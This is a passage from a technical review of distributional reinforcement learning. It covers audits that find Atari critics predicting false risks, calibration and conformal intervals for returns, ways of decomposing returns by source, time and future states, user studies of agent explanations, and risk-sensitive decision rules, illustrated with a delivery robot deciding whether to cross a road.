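Across all 1,617 audited states, no claim passed the confirmation test after Prasad pooled the agents for each game and adjusted for the number of tests. The correlation between predicted and simulated gaps was close to zero for every algorithm.

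Some of the false claims were easy to recognise. In a fifth of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN, the agent had already lost the ball and could not recover it. In these states, all 2,000 rollouts gave the same return, yet the predicted gap was as high as 0.44.

Large claims are easier to refute than small ones, which partly explains the difference between the top 2% and the rest. To account for this, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's claims at random across its audited states and repeated the analysis. The rollouts refuted 81% of the top shuffled claims and 79% of the top original ones, so the critics' largest claims fit their states no better than randomly assigned claims did.

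Agents that played better did not make more accurate claims. Between 500,000 and 3 million training steps, QR-DQN's average score in Breakout rose from 8.6 to 14.4, but the refutation rate stayed between 81% and 88%. The false claims also differed between agents trained in the same way. When one QR-DQN agent predicted a large gap, the other four typically predicted a gap about 4% as large in the same state.

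### The control task

An audit that confirms nothing might be unable to detect real risk. Prasad therefore built a task with known risks, a corridor of ten steps. At each step, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. The value of g varies from 0 to 2 along the corridor, and the agent can see all the values in advance. The two actions have the same mean reward, so if nothing random followed, the gap between them would be exactly g.

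The same audit of three QR-DQN agents confirmed a real gap in 143 of 147 states, or 97%. The other four had no gap to confirm because g was zero. The correlation between predicted and simulated gaps was 0.92, and the CVaR of the predictions identified the safer action at least 99% of the time. In a harder version with values of g between 0 and 0.4, the audit confirmed at least 96% of the real gaps at every size, including 0.05.

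### Does the critic choose the safer action?

The rollouts also show whether using the critic's predictions to choose actions would reduce risk. Prasad took the top-ranked states in which the two actions clearly differed in their true CVaR(0.1), and compared choosing the safer action by the CVaR of the predicted returns with choosing it by their mean alone. The table gives the percentage of states in which each method chose correctly.

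| Algorithm | Game | States | By CVaR | By mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 27 | 81 | 44 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 35 | 34 | 63 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 27 | 52 | 48 |
| C51 | Breakout | 17 | 65 | 71 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 18 | 28 | 56 |
| C51 | Asterix | 14 | 36 | 57 |

IQN's CVaR also helped in Breakout, where it was right 79% of the time, against 42% for the mean. It was no better than chance in Seaquest, and in Asterix it was right only 47% of the time, against 73% for the mean. Prasad found no rule for predicting whether the advice would help.

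The samples are small, and states from the same agent are not independent. The clearest failure is QR-DQN in Seaquest at α = 0.25, where the critic chose the safer action only 24% of the time. If the states were independent, choosing by coin toss would give a result that bad less than once in 1,000 attempts.

These true differences in CVaR are consistent with the lack of confirmed gaps. In some states, one action can be better at every quantile, which gives it both a higher CVaR and a higher mean. If choosing by the predicted mean picks the wrong action in such a state, the predicted means must be in the wrong order. Some of the errors in the table may therefore have little to do with the shape of the distributions.

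### Repairs that did not work

Prasad tried three repairs, including training QR-DQN to maximise CVaR(0.25) instead of the mean. The rollouts still refuted 88% to 98% of its top claims and confirmed none.

Another approach was to average the quantiles of five critics. This lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but barely changed it in Seaquest. It produced eight confirmed claims in Breakout and none in the other games. A later section covers using several critics to measure ignorance.

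The third repair was recalibration, which adjusts the size of the predicted gaps to fit the simulated ones while keeping their order. Prasad fitted the adjustment on some states and tested it on others. On the control task, it removed all refutations and kept at least 98% of the real gaps. On the games, it lowered the refutation rate only by shrinking the top claims to between 12% and 22% of their size, which left no real gaps among those reported. Recalibration can correct exaggerated risks but not errors about which states are risky.

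The networks themselves were capable of representing the right answer. When Prasad trained them directly on the simulated returns, they fitted the true distributions.

### How much the games can show

The audit is strong evidence that these critics report risks that do not exist. It is weaker evidence on whether they can find real risks, because the games contain few. If the true gap is close to zero in every state, a large claim is false wherever it appears, so shuffling the claims can hardly change the refutation rate. The correlation between the claims and the true gaps must also be close to zero, because the simulated gaps vary mainly through noise. A critic that was good at locating real risks could therefore get the same results on these games.

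Prasad suspects that the errors come from using a neural network to bootstrap towards the predictions of a changing policy. But the agents on the control task learned in the same way, so this method does not always produce such errors. The control task was easier in other respects, because the size of each gamble was visible, its outcome came immediately, and an episode lasted only ten steps. The audit does not show how well these critics would detect a real risk that was hidden or delayed, such as a collision several seconds after the robot steps into the road.

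A further audit covered two existing QR-DQN agents trained on the full Atari versions of Breakout and Seaquest. Rollouts refuted all 14 top claims in Breakout and two of 14 in Seaquest. The audit added randomly repeated actions, which were absent during training. The critics were therefore tested in a different environment from the one they had learned about, and Prasad does not count this audit as an independent replication.

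### Good fits in small environments

Earlier tests often found that predicted returns closely matched real ones. One example is the grid world of Dabney and colleagues, where random moves, a steady wind and the doorway between two rooms together produced returns with several peaks. But that critic used a table instead of a network, learned about a fixed policy for 10,000 episodes, and was tested only at the starting state. Prasad's critics were networks that learned while their policies changed, and the audit concentrated on the largest gaps they predicted. If predictions contain random errors, the largest predicted gaps will tend to have the largest errors, so a critic can look accurate on average but inaccurate on those gaps.

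The choice of algorithm also affects how accurately the return distribution is learned in small environments. Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues tested several methods on a seven-by-seven grid with a target, a trap and random movement (*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, 2021). All of them learned to act optimally. C51 and two new methods, which learned a density or a cumulative distribution function, preserved the distribution's separate peaks. QR-DQN, IQN and the related method FQF learned the correct mean but not the correct shape.

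Théate and colleagues attribute this to averaging quantiles across possible next states. For WAIT, the next state leads to a return of either +8 or +4. Averaging the two at every quantile level gives a guaranteed +6, which has the right mean but no spread. This explains why their own quantile method fails, since it compares predictions and targets level by level. The explanation is less convincing for QR-DQN, which compares every predicted atom with every target atom and so can keep both returns. The Huber loss that QR-DQN normally uses is another possible cause, since it also shrinks the spread.

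An accurate mean is therefore little evidence that the whole distribution is accurate. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) gives another example, in a chain of states with a reward only at the end. With one training loss, the predicted distribution could collapse, but its mean remained comparable to the means from critics that fitted the distribution well.

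*Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a new flow method in three small environments with known return distributions. The method closely matched all three distributions. Value Flows, the method from the previous section, became less accurate as the weight on its main loss increased, and it underestimated the variance in long tasks. But better fits did not always bring better performance. On a harder task with three cubes, the new method succeeded in 6% of attempts and Value Flows in 14%.

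Theory also explains why small environments are easier. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with a finite list of states in which the tester can sample any action in any state. To bring the 1-Wasserstein error below ε, it is enough to collect about this many samples for each state and action, ignoring constants and logarithms:

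1 / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100, and about 100 million samples for each pair are enough for an error below 1, though fewer may do. Zhang and colleagues also construct confidence sets for the estimated distribution. For learned quantiles, *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how much the estimates vary from one dataset to another, and develops a theory of this variation.

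### Testing a critic in another domain

Road traffic contains far more risk that depends on the action than these games do, so a larger share of a driving critic's top claims may be true. Each new domain still needs its own test, because the audit can't be used to estimate that share and a classifier using 13 features of the predicted distributions was no better at spotting false claims than one using only the size of the claims.

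A developer could start with a simulation like the control task, setting the collision rate at a kerb to 0, 1, 5 and 10% and checking whether the critic's predictions change to match. Moving the collision to later in the trip would show whether the critic can also learn delayed risks. The developer could also test states in which nothing can go wrong. Any gap the critic predicts there must be an error, and its size gives an idea of how large other gaps have to be before they deserve attention.

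Computing cost is a small obstacle in simple simulators. Prasad's project ran 9.6 million rollouts across 2,450 states for less than $9. Realism is a larger obstacle. A physical robot cannot repeat the same crossing thousands of times, and an audit in simulation compares the critic only with the simulator. If simulated drivers brake more reliably than real ones, a critic can pass the audit and still underestimate the danger.

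### Calibration

Without restarts, a tester has only one return for each recorded decision but can still check many predictions together. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) defines two standards. Under quantile calibration, a tenth of the returns fall at or below their predicted 0.1-quantiles, half fall at or below their predicted medians, and so on for every level. Distribution calibration is stricter because it requires that, among cases with the same predicted distribution, the returns follow that distribution.

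Counting the returns at or below a predicted quantile is a reliable check only when returns are continuous. The 0.1-quantile of CROSS is +10, and every return is at or below +10, so the count would be 100% instead of the expected 10% and a perfect critic would appear to fail. The tester can correct for this by breaking ties at random in proportion to the predicted probabilities.

Even a distribution-calibrated critic may not be useful. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that a predictor that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequencies is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all roads are busy, with a 10% collision rate, and the other half are quiet, with no collisions. A critic that predicts a 5% collision rate everywhere is calibrated, because 5% of all crossings end in a collision. It gives CROSS a mean of 7 on every road,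 so a robot that maximises the mean always crosses. But on busy roads the true mean of CROSS is 4, and waiting would return 6.

Simeone shows that an agent that trusts a calibrated predictor does as well on average as any agent with no other information. The robot expects an average return of 7 and receives it. But a robot that could tell busy roads from quiet ones would wait at the busy ones and cross the quiet ones, averaging 8 with no collisions.

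### Conformal intervals for returns

Conformal prediction uses past errors to construct intervals that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. In the simplest version, the developer trains a predictor, applies it to 99 new cases and sorts the errors by size. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. Extending the next prediction by that 90th error in both directions gives a 90% interval, even if the predictor is poor.

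Reinforcement learning breaks the assumptions behind this argument. Successive states depend on each other, a new policy visits different states, and a recording may stop before the full return is known. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, adapt the method as follows:

1. Train a distributional critic on part of the data and hold back the rest.
2. Draw a random sample of held-back states, favouring those that resemble the states the policy will start from. If the data come from a different policy, also favour sequences of actions that the new policy is more likely to take.
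3. For each state, add up the next k discounted rewards. Then draw a return from the critic's prediction for the state reached, multiply it by γᵏ, and add it to the total. The result is a pseudo-return, which replaces the unknown full return.
4. Measure the difference between each pseudo-return and the critic's predicted mean. For 90% coverage, use a percentile of these errors above the 90th, such as the 95th, as the half-width of an interval.
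5. Repeat with new samples, 50 times in the experiments, and keep every return that lies in a large enough share of the intervals. If step 4 used the 95th percentile, that share is at least half.

In two simulated problems, these intervals contained the true return about 90% of the time, as intended. Intervals taken directly from the critic's quantiles contained it less often. A larger k makes the method less dependent on the critic, but it also widened the intervals in the experiments.

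The formal guarantee is weaker than 90%. With unlimited held-back data and perfect sampling weights, Gan and colleagues prove that the coverage is at least

1 − α − √(2LγᵏW),

where W is the critic's expected error, measured as the largest 1-Wasserstein distance over all states, and L is the highest density that any return distribution reaches. Suppose that returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so L is about 0.2, and that W is 0.1 and γ is 0.8. For a 90% interval, the guaranteed coverage is then 72% with k = 1 and 79% with k = 5. Errors in the sampling weights lower it further. The guarantee also excludes distributions like CROSS, which concentrate probability on single values and so have no finite L.

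### Why good coverage may not help a decision

An interval can achieve its stated coverage and still exclude a rare disaster. Suppose the critic correctly predicts a mean return of 7 for CROSS, and the developer calibrates the interval on crossings alone. The error is 3 for a safe crossing and 57 for a collision. Since 95% of crossings are safe, the 90% interval is 7 ± 3, or +4 to +10, which covers 95% of outcomes but excludes every collision. The corresponding interval for WAIT is +4 to +8, so a robot that compared the lower ends would find no difference in risk. At 99% coverage, the interval for CROSS would run from −50 to +64, although no return exceeds +10.

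If the developer instead used the same width for both actions, ranking them by the lower end would always give the same order as ranking them by the mean.

Simeone shows that if a set contains the true outcome with probability 1 − α in the present situation, an agent can choose the action whose worst result within the set is best, and will do at least that well with probability 1 − α. This guarantee applies to a quantile, also called value-at-risk. It does not limit losses in the remaining cases, which are the ones that CVaR averages.

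Standard conformal methods guarantee coverage on average over all situations, not in the present one. *JUCAL* (2026) warns that this average can hide poor coverage in particular regions. If nine roads in ten are quiet, a method could reach 90% coverage by covering every outcome on quiet roads and none on busy ones.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) explains that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every input without assumptions about the data. If outcomes change smoothly with the input, a method that gives more weight to similar past cases can come close to this guarantee, with an error that shrinks roughly as n^(−s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of past cases, s measures the smoothness, and d is the number of input variables. A robot that uses camera images has thousands of these variables. With s = 1, halving the error takes about 16 times as much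 data for two variables and about 4,000 times as much for ten.

Developers can also build calibration into training. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) adds a term to a quantile critic's loss that rewards correct coverage, but notes that the coverage guarantee may not hold in reinforcement learning because the data keep changing. Prasad did not audit critics trained this way and says they may behave differently from those in the study.

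*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) shows that correct coverage for each action separately does not ensure correct coverage for the action the agent picks. Suppose that the predicted lower limit for CROSS is too high in 10% of situations, and the limit for WAIT is too high in a different 10%. Each action has 90% coverage. But a limit that is too high makes an action look safer, so a robot that picks the action with the highest lower limit may pick the action with the wrong limit in all of these situations, which would reduce its coverage to 80%.

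Zheng and Jin instead calibrate the predictions for the action that the decision rule selects. In simulations and a real email-marketing experiment, this maintained the stated coverage and produced better decisions than existing methods. But their method is for single decisions. A robot's return also depends on its later actions, so a developer who changes the decision rule would have to collect new returns under that rule and calibrate again.

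## Finding out which events lie behind the peaks

Suppose an audit confirms that crossing has a 5% chance of a return near −50. The robot's operator still doesn't know what happens in those cases, because a return is a sum of rewards and different events can add up to the same total. Perhaps a car hits the robot in 3% of crossings, which gives a reward of −50. In another 2%, a wheel catches in a drain cover and the robot blocks the road for 50 steps at −1 each. Without discounting, both outcomes have a return of −50, so they appear as a single peak. Anyone fixing the problem needs to tell them apart, because better car detection wouldn't stop wheels from catching in drain covers.

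One event can also produce several peaks. With a discount of 0.95, an immediate collision gives a return of −50, but a collision 20 steps later gives about −18. Critics that keep peaks apart, such as the flows described earlier, don't solve either problem, because adding up the rewards discards the information about which events produced them. An agent has to predict something more detailed than the total to keep that information.

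### Splitting the return by source

If the designer labels every reward with its source, the agent can learn a separate return distribution for each source. The robot would then predict a 3% chance of losing 50 to collisions and a 2% chance of losing 50 to delays, so the operator would see that the peak has two causes.

In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried to find such a split without labels. Their agent builds on Rainbow, an advanced variant of C51, and receives only the total reward. For each action, its network outputs two or three distributions of "sub-returns", which it combines by convolution. To get the probability of a given total, it multiplies the probabilities of the sub-returns in each combination that adds up to that total, then sums the products. Training compares this combined distribution with the usual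 Bellman target.

So far, nothing would stop the network from splitting every reward evenly between the sub-returns. The training loss therefore includes a term that encourages the sub-returns to favour different actions. For each pair of sub-returns, the program finds the action that is best according to each one alone, and the term lowers the loss if those two actions lead to different distributions of the total.

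In the game Seaquest, a submarine scores by shooting sharks and rescuing divers, and must surface for oxygen. One sub-return accounted for most of the reward when the submarine was near the surface, and the other when it was shooting sharks. When Lin and colleagues let the submarine follow only the first sub-return, it stayed near the surface, and when it followed only the second, it dived and attacked until it ran out of oxygen. The method outscored Rainbow on the six games they tried, with three training runs per game.

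A safety engineer would still have to watch the agent to work out what each sub-return represents, and the split may not match the categories the engineer cares about. The convolution also assumes that the sub-returns are independent. Lin and colleagues accept that sub-returns usually aren't independent, but their agent performed much worse when they tried to model the dependence.

Assuming that the sub-returns are independent can hide how harms combine. Suppose that 5% of crossings end in an accident that always brings a loss of 25 for damage to the robot and another 25 for an injured pedestrian. Even if each sub-return has the right probabilities, convolution gives a total loss of 50 a probability of only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. It also gives a total loss of 25 a probability of 9.5%, although that total never occurs. Since training fits only the total, the network could correct it by assigning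 the whole loss of 50 to one sub-return, but the split would then no longer show both the damage and the injury.

### Keeping the links between sources

A joint return distribution gives the probability of each combination of returns from different sources. MD3QN, a method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), learns such a distribution but needs labelled rewards. For each action, the network outputs a set of sample vectors, each describing one possible future. For CROSS, with arrival, collision and delay as the sources, the vectors would be (10, 0, 0), (0, −50, 0) and (0, 0, −50). To investigate the peak at −50, the operator selects the vectors whose entries sum to about −50 and reads those entries. Three-fifths of the selected vectors would show a collision and two-fifths a delay.

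Training follows the distributional Bellman equation, with vectors in place of single numbers. The agent adjusts its predicted vectors to resemble the set of target vectors that the equation gives. Resemblance is measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar points are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact update is a contraction, as it is for a single return.

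Experiments in three mazes, which the network saw only as images, tested whether the method captures links between sources of reward. In one maze, collecting either of two rewards ruled out the other. In another, the agent collected both rewards or neither. The third had four sources with more complicated links. The agent followed a fixed random policy, and the network trained on 1.25 million frames. When plotted, 200 predicted vectors closely matched 200 real ones in each maze, so the network had learned which rewards exclude each other and which come together. The comparison covered only the starting state of each maze.

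On six Atari games, MD3QN scored at least as well as a method that learns a separate average return for each reward source. It did not consistently outscore MMDQN, a similar method that learns only the distribution of the total return. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Atari scores may not depend on the joint distribution. A developer would therefore choose a joint critic to see how returns from different sources are related, or to enforce several linked safety limits, rather than to get higher scores.

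The memory and computation needed depend on how the critic represents the distribution. A grid with 51 values per source needs 2,601 points for two sources and 132,651 for three. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) presents the first practical algorithms with convergence guarantees for this problem, in environments small enough to list every state. Its grid method provably converges when it learns from samples, but the proof requires allowing some of the learned "probabilities" to be negative, though they still add up to one. The paper also analyses sets of sample vectors like MD3QN's. When the calculation uses a known model of the environment, the error bound for these sets grows much more slowly with the number of sources than the bound for the grid. No such guarantee was known for the way MD3QN learns from experience.

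In 100 random environments with two sources, the grid method became much more accurate with more points. The sample-vector method was good with few vectors but improved little with more, perhaps because the vectors became stuck in clusters. With three sources, the grid could still be more accurate, but only with far more points. Wiltzer and colleagues conclude that grids suit problems with few sources, such as one reward and one safety cost, and expect sample vectors to suit problems with many.

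A designer could add an entry to these vectors that counts cyclists who fall while avoiding the robot, even if those falls don't affect the reward. The joint distribution also gives the return distribution for any weighted sum of the entries, so the designer could penalize those falls later and see the effect on the tail without retraining the critic. Events that share an entry still can't be told apart. If "collision" covers both lamp posts and pedestrians, the critic's output doesn't show which the robot is likely to hit.

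### Splitting the return by time

Timing can separate events that have the same total. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount of 0.95, the values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Broken down over five steps, the same values are:

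- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The breakdown shows that both routes collect 4 points, and that the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

Temporal reward decomposition changes the critic's output from one number to N + 1 numbers, which add up to the ordinary value. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last is the expected total of all later discounted rewards. The training target starts with the reward just received, followed by the next state's predictions, discounted and moved one place along because a reward four steps from the next state is five steps from the current one. The last two predictions are then added together to keep the list the same length.

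Towers and colleagues retrained existing DQN agents in this way on three Atari games. In one set of runs with N at 25, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three, and training was about 10% slower. The predictions also made sense. In Space Invaders, where the player can shoot only at intervals, the expected rewards formed spikes eight or nine steps apart. The nearest spikes were narrow, while those more than 20 steps away spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. In Seaquest, the predicted reward came sooner after firing than after doing nothing, and beyond that the predictions for the two actions were the same.

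Suppose the robot can collide only at the third step. The decomposition would show an expected loss of 1.5 at that step (3% of 50), then an expected loss of 0.02 at each of the 50 steps for which the robot might be stuck. This separates a sudden loss from a drawn-out one. But these are averages, so a 3% chance of losing 50 looks the same as a certain loss of 1.5. Towers and colleagues read the expected reward as a probability only in games where each reward is either zero or one fixed value.

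*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by predicting chosen events as well as rewards. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value at a given step is its probability. The agent learns the prediction for ten steps ahead from the next state's prediction for nine steps ahead, and so on down to the present. It can also learn about actions it would not choose, so a developer can compare CROSS with WAIT whichever the robot prefers. In a taxi simulation with limited fuel, the average errors were small but the worst ones were large. Those large errors matter because an operator investigating a possible disaster may well be looking at an unusual state, where the average error is a poor guide to accuracy.

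If an event can happen only once per trip, such as a collision that ends it, the operator can add its probabilities over all steps to get the total risk. Events that can repeat are harder to interpret. A 2% probability of being stuck at each of 50 steps might mean that one crossing in 50 is stuck throughout, or that brief, unrelated delays affect almost two-thirds of crossings. If each stuck step loses 1, the expected loss per crossing is 1 in both cases, but a loss of 50 is realistic only in the first.

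Salomonsson's thesis extends the same approach to predict a full distribution of outcomes at each future step. This can distinguish a certain loss of 1.5 from a 3% chance of losing 50. But separate distributions don't show how the steps are linked, so they would not show whether the robot faces one long blockage or many short delays. The thesis tests the method on balancing a pole on a cart and on adjusting antennas in a simulated mobile network. The method performed about as well as standard methods when used to control the agent.

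### Predicting future states

All these methods require the designer to choose the rewards or events before training. An agent can instead learn which states it will visit and apply the rewards afterwards. The established way is to learn the successor measure, the expected share of future time that the agent will spend in each state, with later steps counting for less. The mean return is the sum of each state's share times its reward, divided by 1 − γ.

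But an average over futures loses the same information as an average over returns. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a T-shaped maze. At the fork, the agent turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 and goes left with probability 1/3. The ordinary successor measure averages the three paths into a single distribution of where the agent spends its time, while the paper's distributional successor measure keeps a separate distribution for each path, along with that path's probability.

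Suppose the robot is at the kerb, γ is 0.8, and from the next step on the robot stays on the far side (95%), under a car (3%) or stuck in the road (2%). The present step has a weight of 1 − γ, so every map has 0.2 on the kerb and 0.8 on one of the three end states. If the reward is 2.5 for each step on the far side and −12.5 for each step in either bad state, the far-side map has a return of 0.8 × 2.5 / 0.2 = 10 and the other two both have a return of −50.

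The two bad outcomes still share a return peak, but the agent has stored them separately. If the designer later reduces the penalty for being stuck to 2.5 per step, the return for that outcome becomes −10 and the peak splits into 3% at −50 and 2% at −10, with no new training. The designer could also get the distribution of time spent stuck by setting the reward to 1 for being stuck and 0 for everything else.

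To learn these maps, Wiltzer and colleagues train a fixed number of generative models, each of which produces sample states from one kind of future. Under a version of the Bellman equation, the map from the present state combines that state, with weight 1 − γ, and the next state's map, with weight γ. They report much more accurate return distributions than they got from a learned model that simulates one step at a time and so accumulates errors. The theory paper on multivariate returns also reports accurate predictions for rewards chosen after training, in a simulation with only three states.

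The approach has several limits:

- Each generative model has equal weight, so representing a one-in-20 collision accurately takes about 20 of them.
- The reward has to depend only on the state. If it also contains chance, the maps are not enough to recover the return distribution.
- A map records weighted time and not the order of events. With γ at 0.8, being stuck for the present step alone counts about as much as being stuck forever from the seventh step on.
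- The maps describe the current policy, and a robot trained with a new penalty might behave differently.

### Sampling futures and grouping them

The most direct method is to run the action many times and record what happens. Prasad's audit kept only the discounted returns from its 2,000 rollouts per action, but a developer could learn more from the same runs:

1. Record the rewards and the events in each run, including events that earn no reward.
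2. Group the runs by what happened, for example by the most serious event.
3. Report how common each group is and what returns it has, and keep a recording of a typical run.

For CROSS, the typical result would be as follows, if we include the cyclists from the earlier section who fall in 3% of crossings.

| What happened | Runs out of 2,000 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The robot arrived and nobody was hurt | 1,840 | +10 |
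| The robot arrived and a cyclist fell | 60 | +10 |
| A car hit the robot | 60 | −50 |
| The robot was stuck in the road | 40 | −50 |

The return distribution has two peaks, but there are four outcome modes, and one of the harmful ones, getting stuck, is in the good peak. Studying only the peak at −50 would not have revealed it. With 2,000 runs, the estimated probability of getting stuck would usually fall between 1.4% and 2.6%, which is precise enough to show that it is a real part of the problem.

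Grouping runs by a fixed list of events finds only the events the developer listed. A clustering program, which groups similar runs automatically, could also find events the developer didn't expect. But its groups depend on how it measures similarity, so it might separate sunny crossings from rainy ones and put a near miss with the uneventful arrivals. Developers could use the list first and then watch a sample of the runs that match nothing on it.

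Without a simulator, the agent could use a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Small errors matter more here because each prediction feeds into the next. If a model has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, about 39% of its 50-step futures will contain at least one. A collision in a sampled future may therefore come from a model error, and the samples may miss a real danger.

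Past recordings are another source of possible futures. The program in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) searches 60,000 recorded moments for those most similar to the present one, judging similarity by the activity inside the agent's network. It then plays what happened next as two five-second videos. These show real events, but two videos will probably miss a rare one. If each video had a one-in-20 chance of containing a collision, nine pairs in ten would show none, and a viewer would need 59 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To explain a tail, a display should therefore pick a recording from each group and state how common the group is.

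### What a plotted distribution explains

Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, treat the return distribution itself as an explanation. They claim that access to the learned distributions makes an agent's decisions much easier to understand. Their agent scores each action by a weighted average of its mean return and its 0.1-quantile. They trained it on three nine-square grids with risks such as an uncertain reward, a wind that pushes the agent back and a trap that works only some of the time.

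For each grid, they chose one state in which the next move largely settles the route and plotted the return distributions there, marking the mean, the quantile and the combined score. These plots show how the agent compares its options. One action has a slightly higher mean but a much worse tail, and the combined score favours the other. The same trade-off appears over whole episodes in the grid with both trap and wind, where the ordinary DQN agent averaged 0.347 with a 0.1-quantile of −1.03, while the cautious agent averaged 0.333 with a 0.1-quantile of 0.018. A developer could also use such a plot to decide how much weight to give the tail.

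They do not show that a reader could identify the cause of a peak in a less familiar task. In a grid with a single trap, anyone who knows the layout can guess what the low peak means. At the kerb, the same kind of plot would show a peak at −50, but the reader could not tell from it whether the car or the drain cover was the cause.

Théate and Ernst judged by eye that the learned distributions were accurate and kept their separate peaks, but they did not test the plots on readers. A critic's learned distribution can include risks that do not exist, as the previous section showed, and a clear plot could make a false risk more convincing.

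### What people learned from explanations

Experiments with people show that liking an explanation is different from understanding the agent. In the first of two surveys for his thesis, Towers asked 26 student volunteers to compare explanations of agents playing three Atari games. Three used videos of past behaviour, and two used heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the agent. Students choosing between the two kinds preferred the videos 83.3% of the time. They also rated how well they understood the agent and whether they could predict its next action, but Towers did not check in this survey whether they were right.

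The second survey, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), did check. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They recruited 100 people online, showed each of them explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

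| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of influential image regions | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants saw the predicted rewards, which came from temporal reward decomposition, as a chart with a summary in words. Of these displays, this is the closest to a plotted return distribution. With it, participants recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards, but they did little better than chance for the other three goals. The thesis describes both explanations of the future as significantly more effective, but participants clearly did better than chance for every goal only with the video.

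Participants also misjudged their own understanding. With the reward chart, about 37% of their confident or very confident answers were correct, compared with about 35% of their unconfident ones. With the description of the next action, only 21% of the most confident answers were correct. Participants rated their understanding almost as highly with this description as with the video, although their accuracy with it was barely better than guessing. Towers and colleagues conclude that such ratings cannot show whether an explanation works. They also note that some participants found the instructions confusing and that the survey did not check whether people were still paying attention, so clearer displays might have done better.

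Two earlier studies used Pac-Man agents with different priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants saw how much of an agent's predicted score came from each source, such as pills or ghosts, which helped them identify the agent's priorities. This is some evidence for splitting returns by source, though the display showed averages, not distributions.

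*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested counterfactual images, which show the smallest change to a scene that would make the agent act differently. The images helped participants understand what the agents were trying to do but did not make their trust in the agents better calibrated. For a safety display, calibrated trust matters more, because an operator has to know when to overrule the machine. Towers and colleagues are more pessimistic about both studies, saying that participants performed poorly while feeling confident, as they did in Towers and colleagues' own study.

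The participants in these experiments did not read return distributions, and none were trained operators who had to decide whether a machine should act. The experiments therefore give no direct evidence that seeing a peak at −50 helps an operator make a better decision.

A test could build on the second survey's design. One group of operators would see only the mean returns of CROSS and WAIT, a second would see the return distributions, and a third would see the distributions with the events labelled. Quantile dot plots could show each distribution as equally likely dots that readers can count. With 100 dots, CROSS would have 95 at +10 and five at −50, with one colour marking the three collisions and another marking the two cases of getting stuck.

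The operators would then say what could go wrong, how likely it was and whether the robot should cross. Rollouts would give the correct answers to the first two questions, and a stated limit on collisions would give the third. Some displays should contain false peaks, because an operator who accepts every peak as real would do badly only when the critic was wrong.

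## Choosing a rule for caution

To choose an action, the agent needs a rule that turns each action's return distribution into a score. The rule determines how much average return the agent gives up for protection against bad outcomes. The table applies eight rules to the robot at the kerb. Z is the return, q(τ) is its τ-quantile, and u is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Formula | CROSS | WAIT | Choice |
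|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[Z] | 7 | 6 | CROSS |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.05 | E[Z] − λVar[Z] | −1.55 | 5.8 | WAIT |
| Value-at-risk, level 0.1 | q(0.1) | 10 | 4 | CROSS |
| Probability of a return below 0 | P(Z < 0) | 5% | 0% | WAIT |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | average of q(τ) up to τ = 0.1 | −20 | 4 | WAIT |
| Spectral: half mean, half CVaR(0.1) | ∫ φ(τ)q(τ) dτ | −6.5 | 5 | WAIT |
| Distortion: Wang, η = −0.75 | E[q(g(u))] | −1.1 | 4.9 | WAIT |
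| Exponential utility, b = 0.05 | −(1/b) ln E[e^(−bZ)] | −3.4 | 5.9 | WAIT |

### Variance, single quantiles and thresholds

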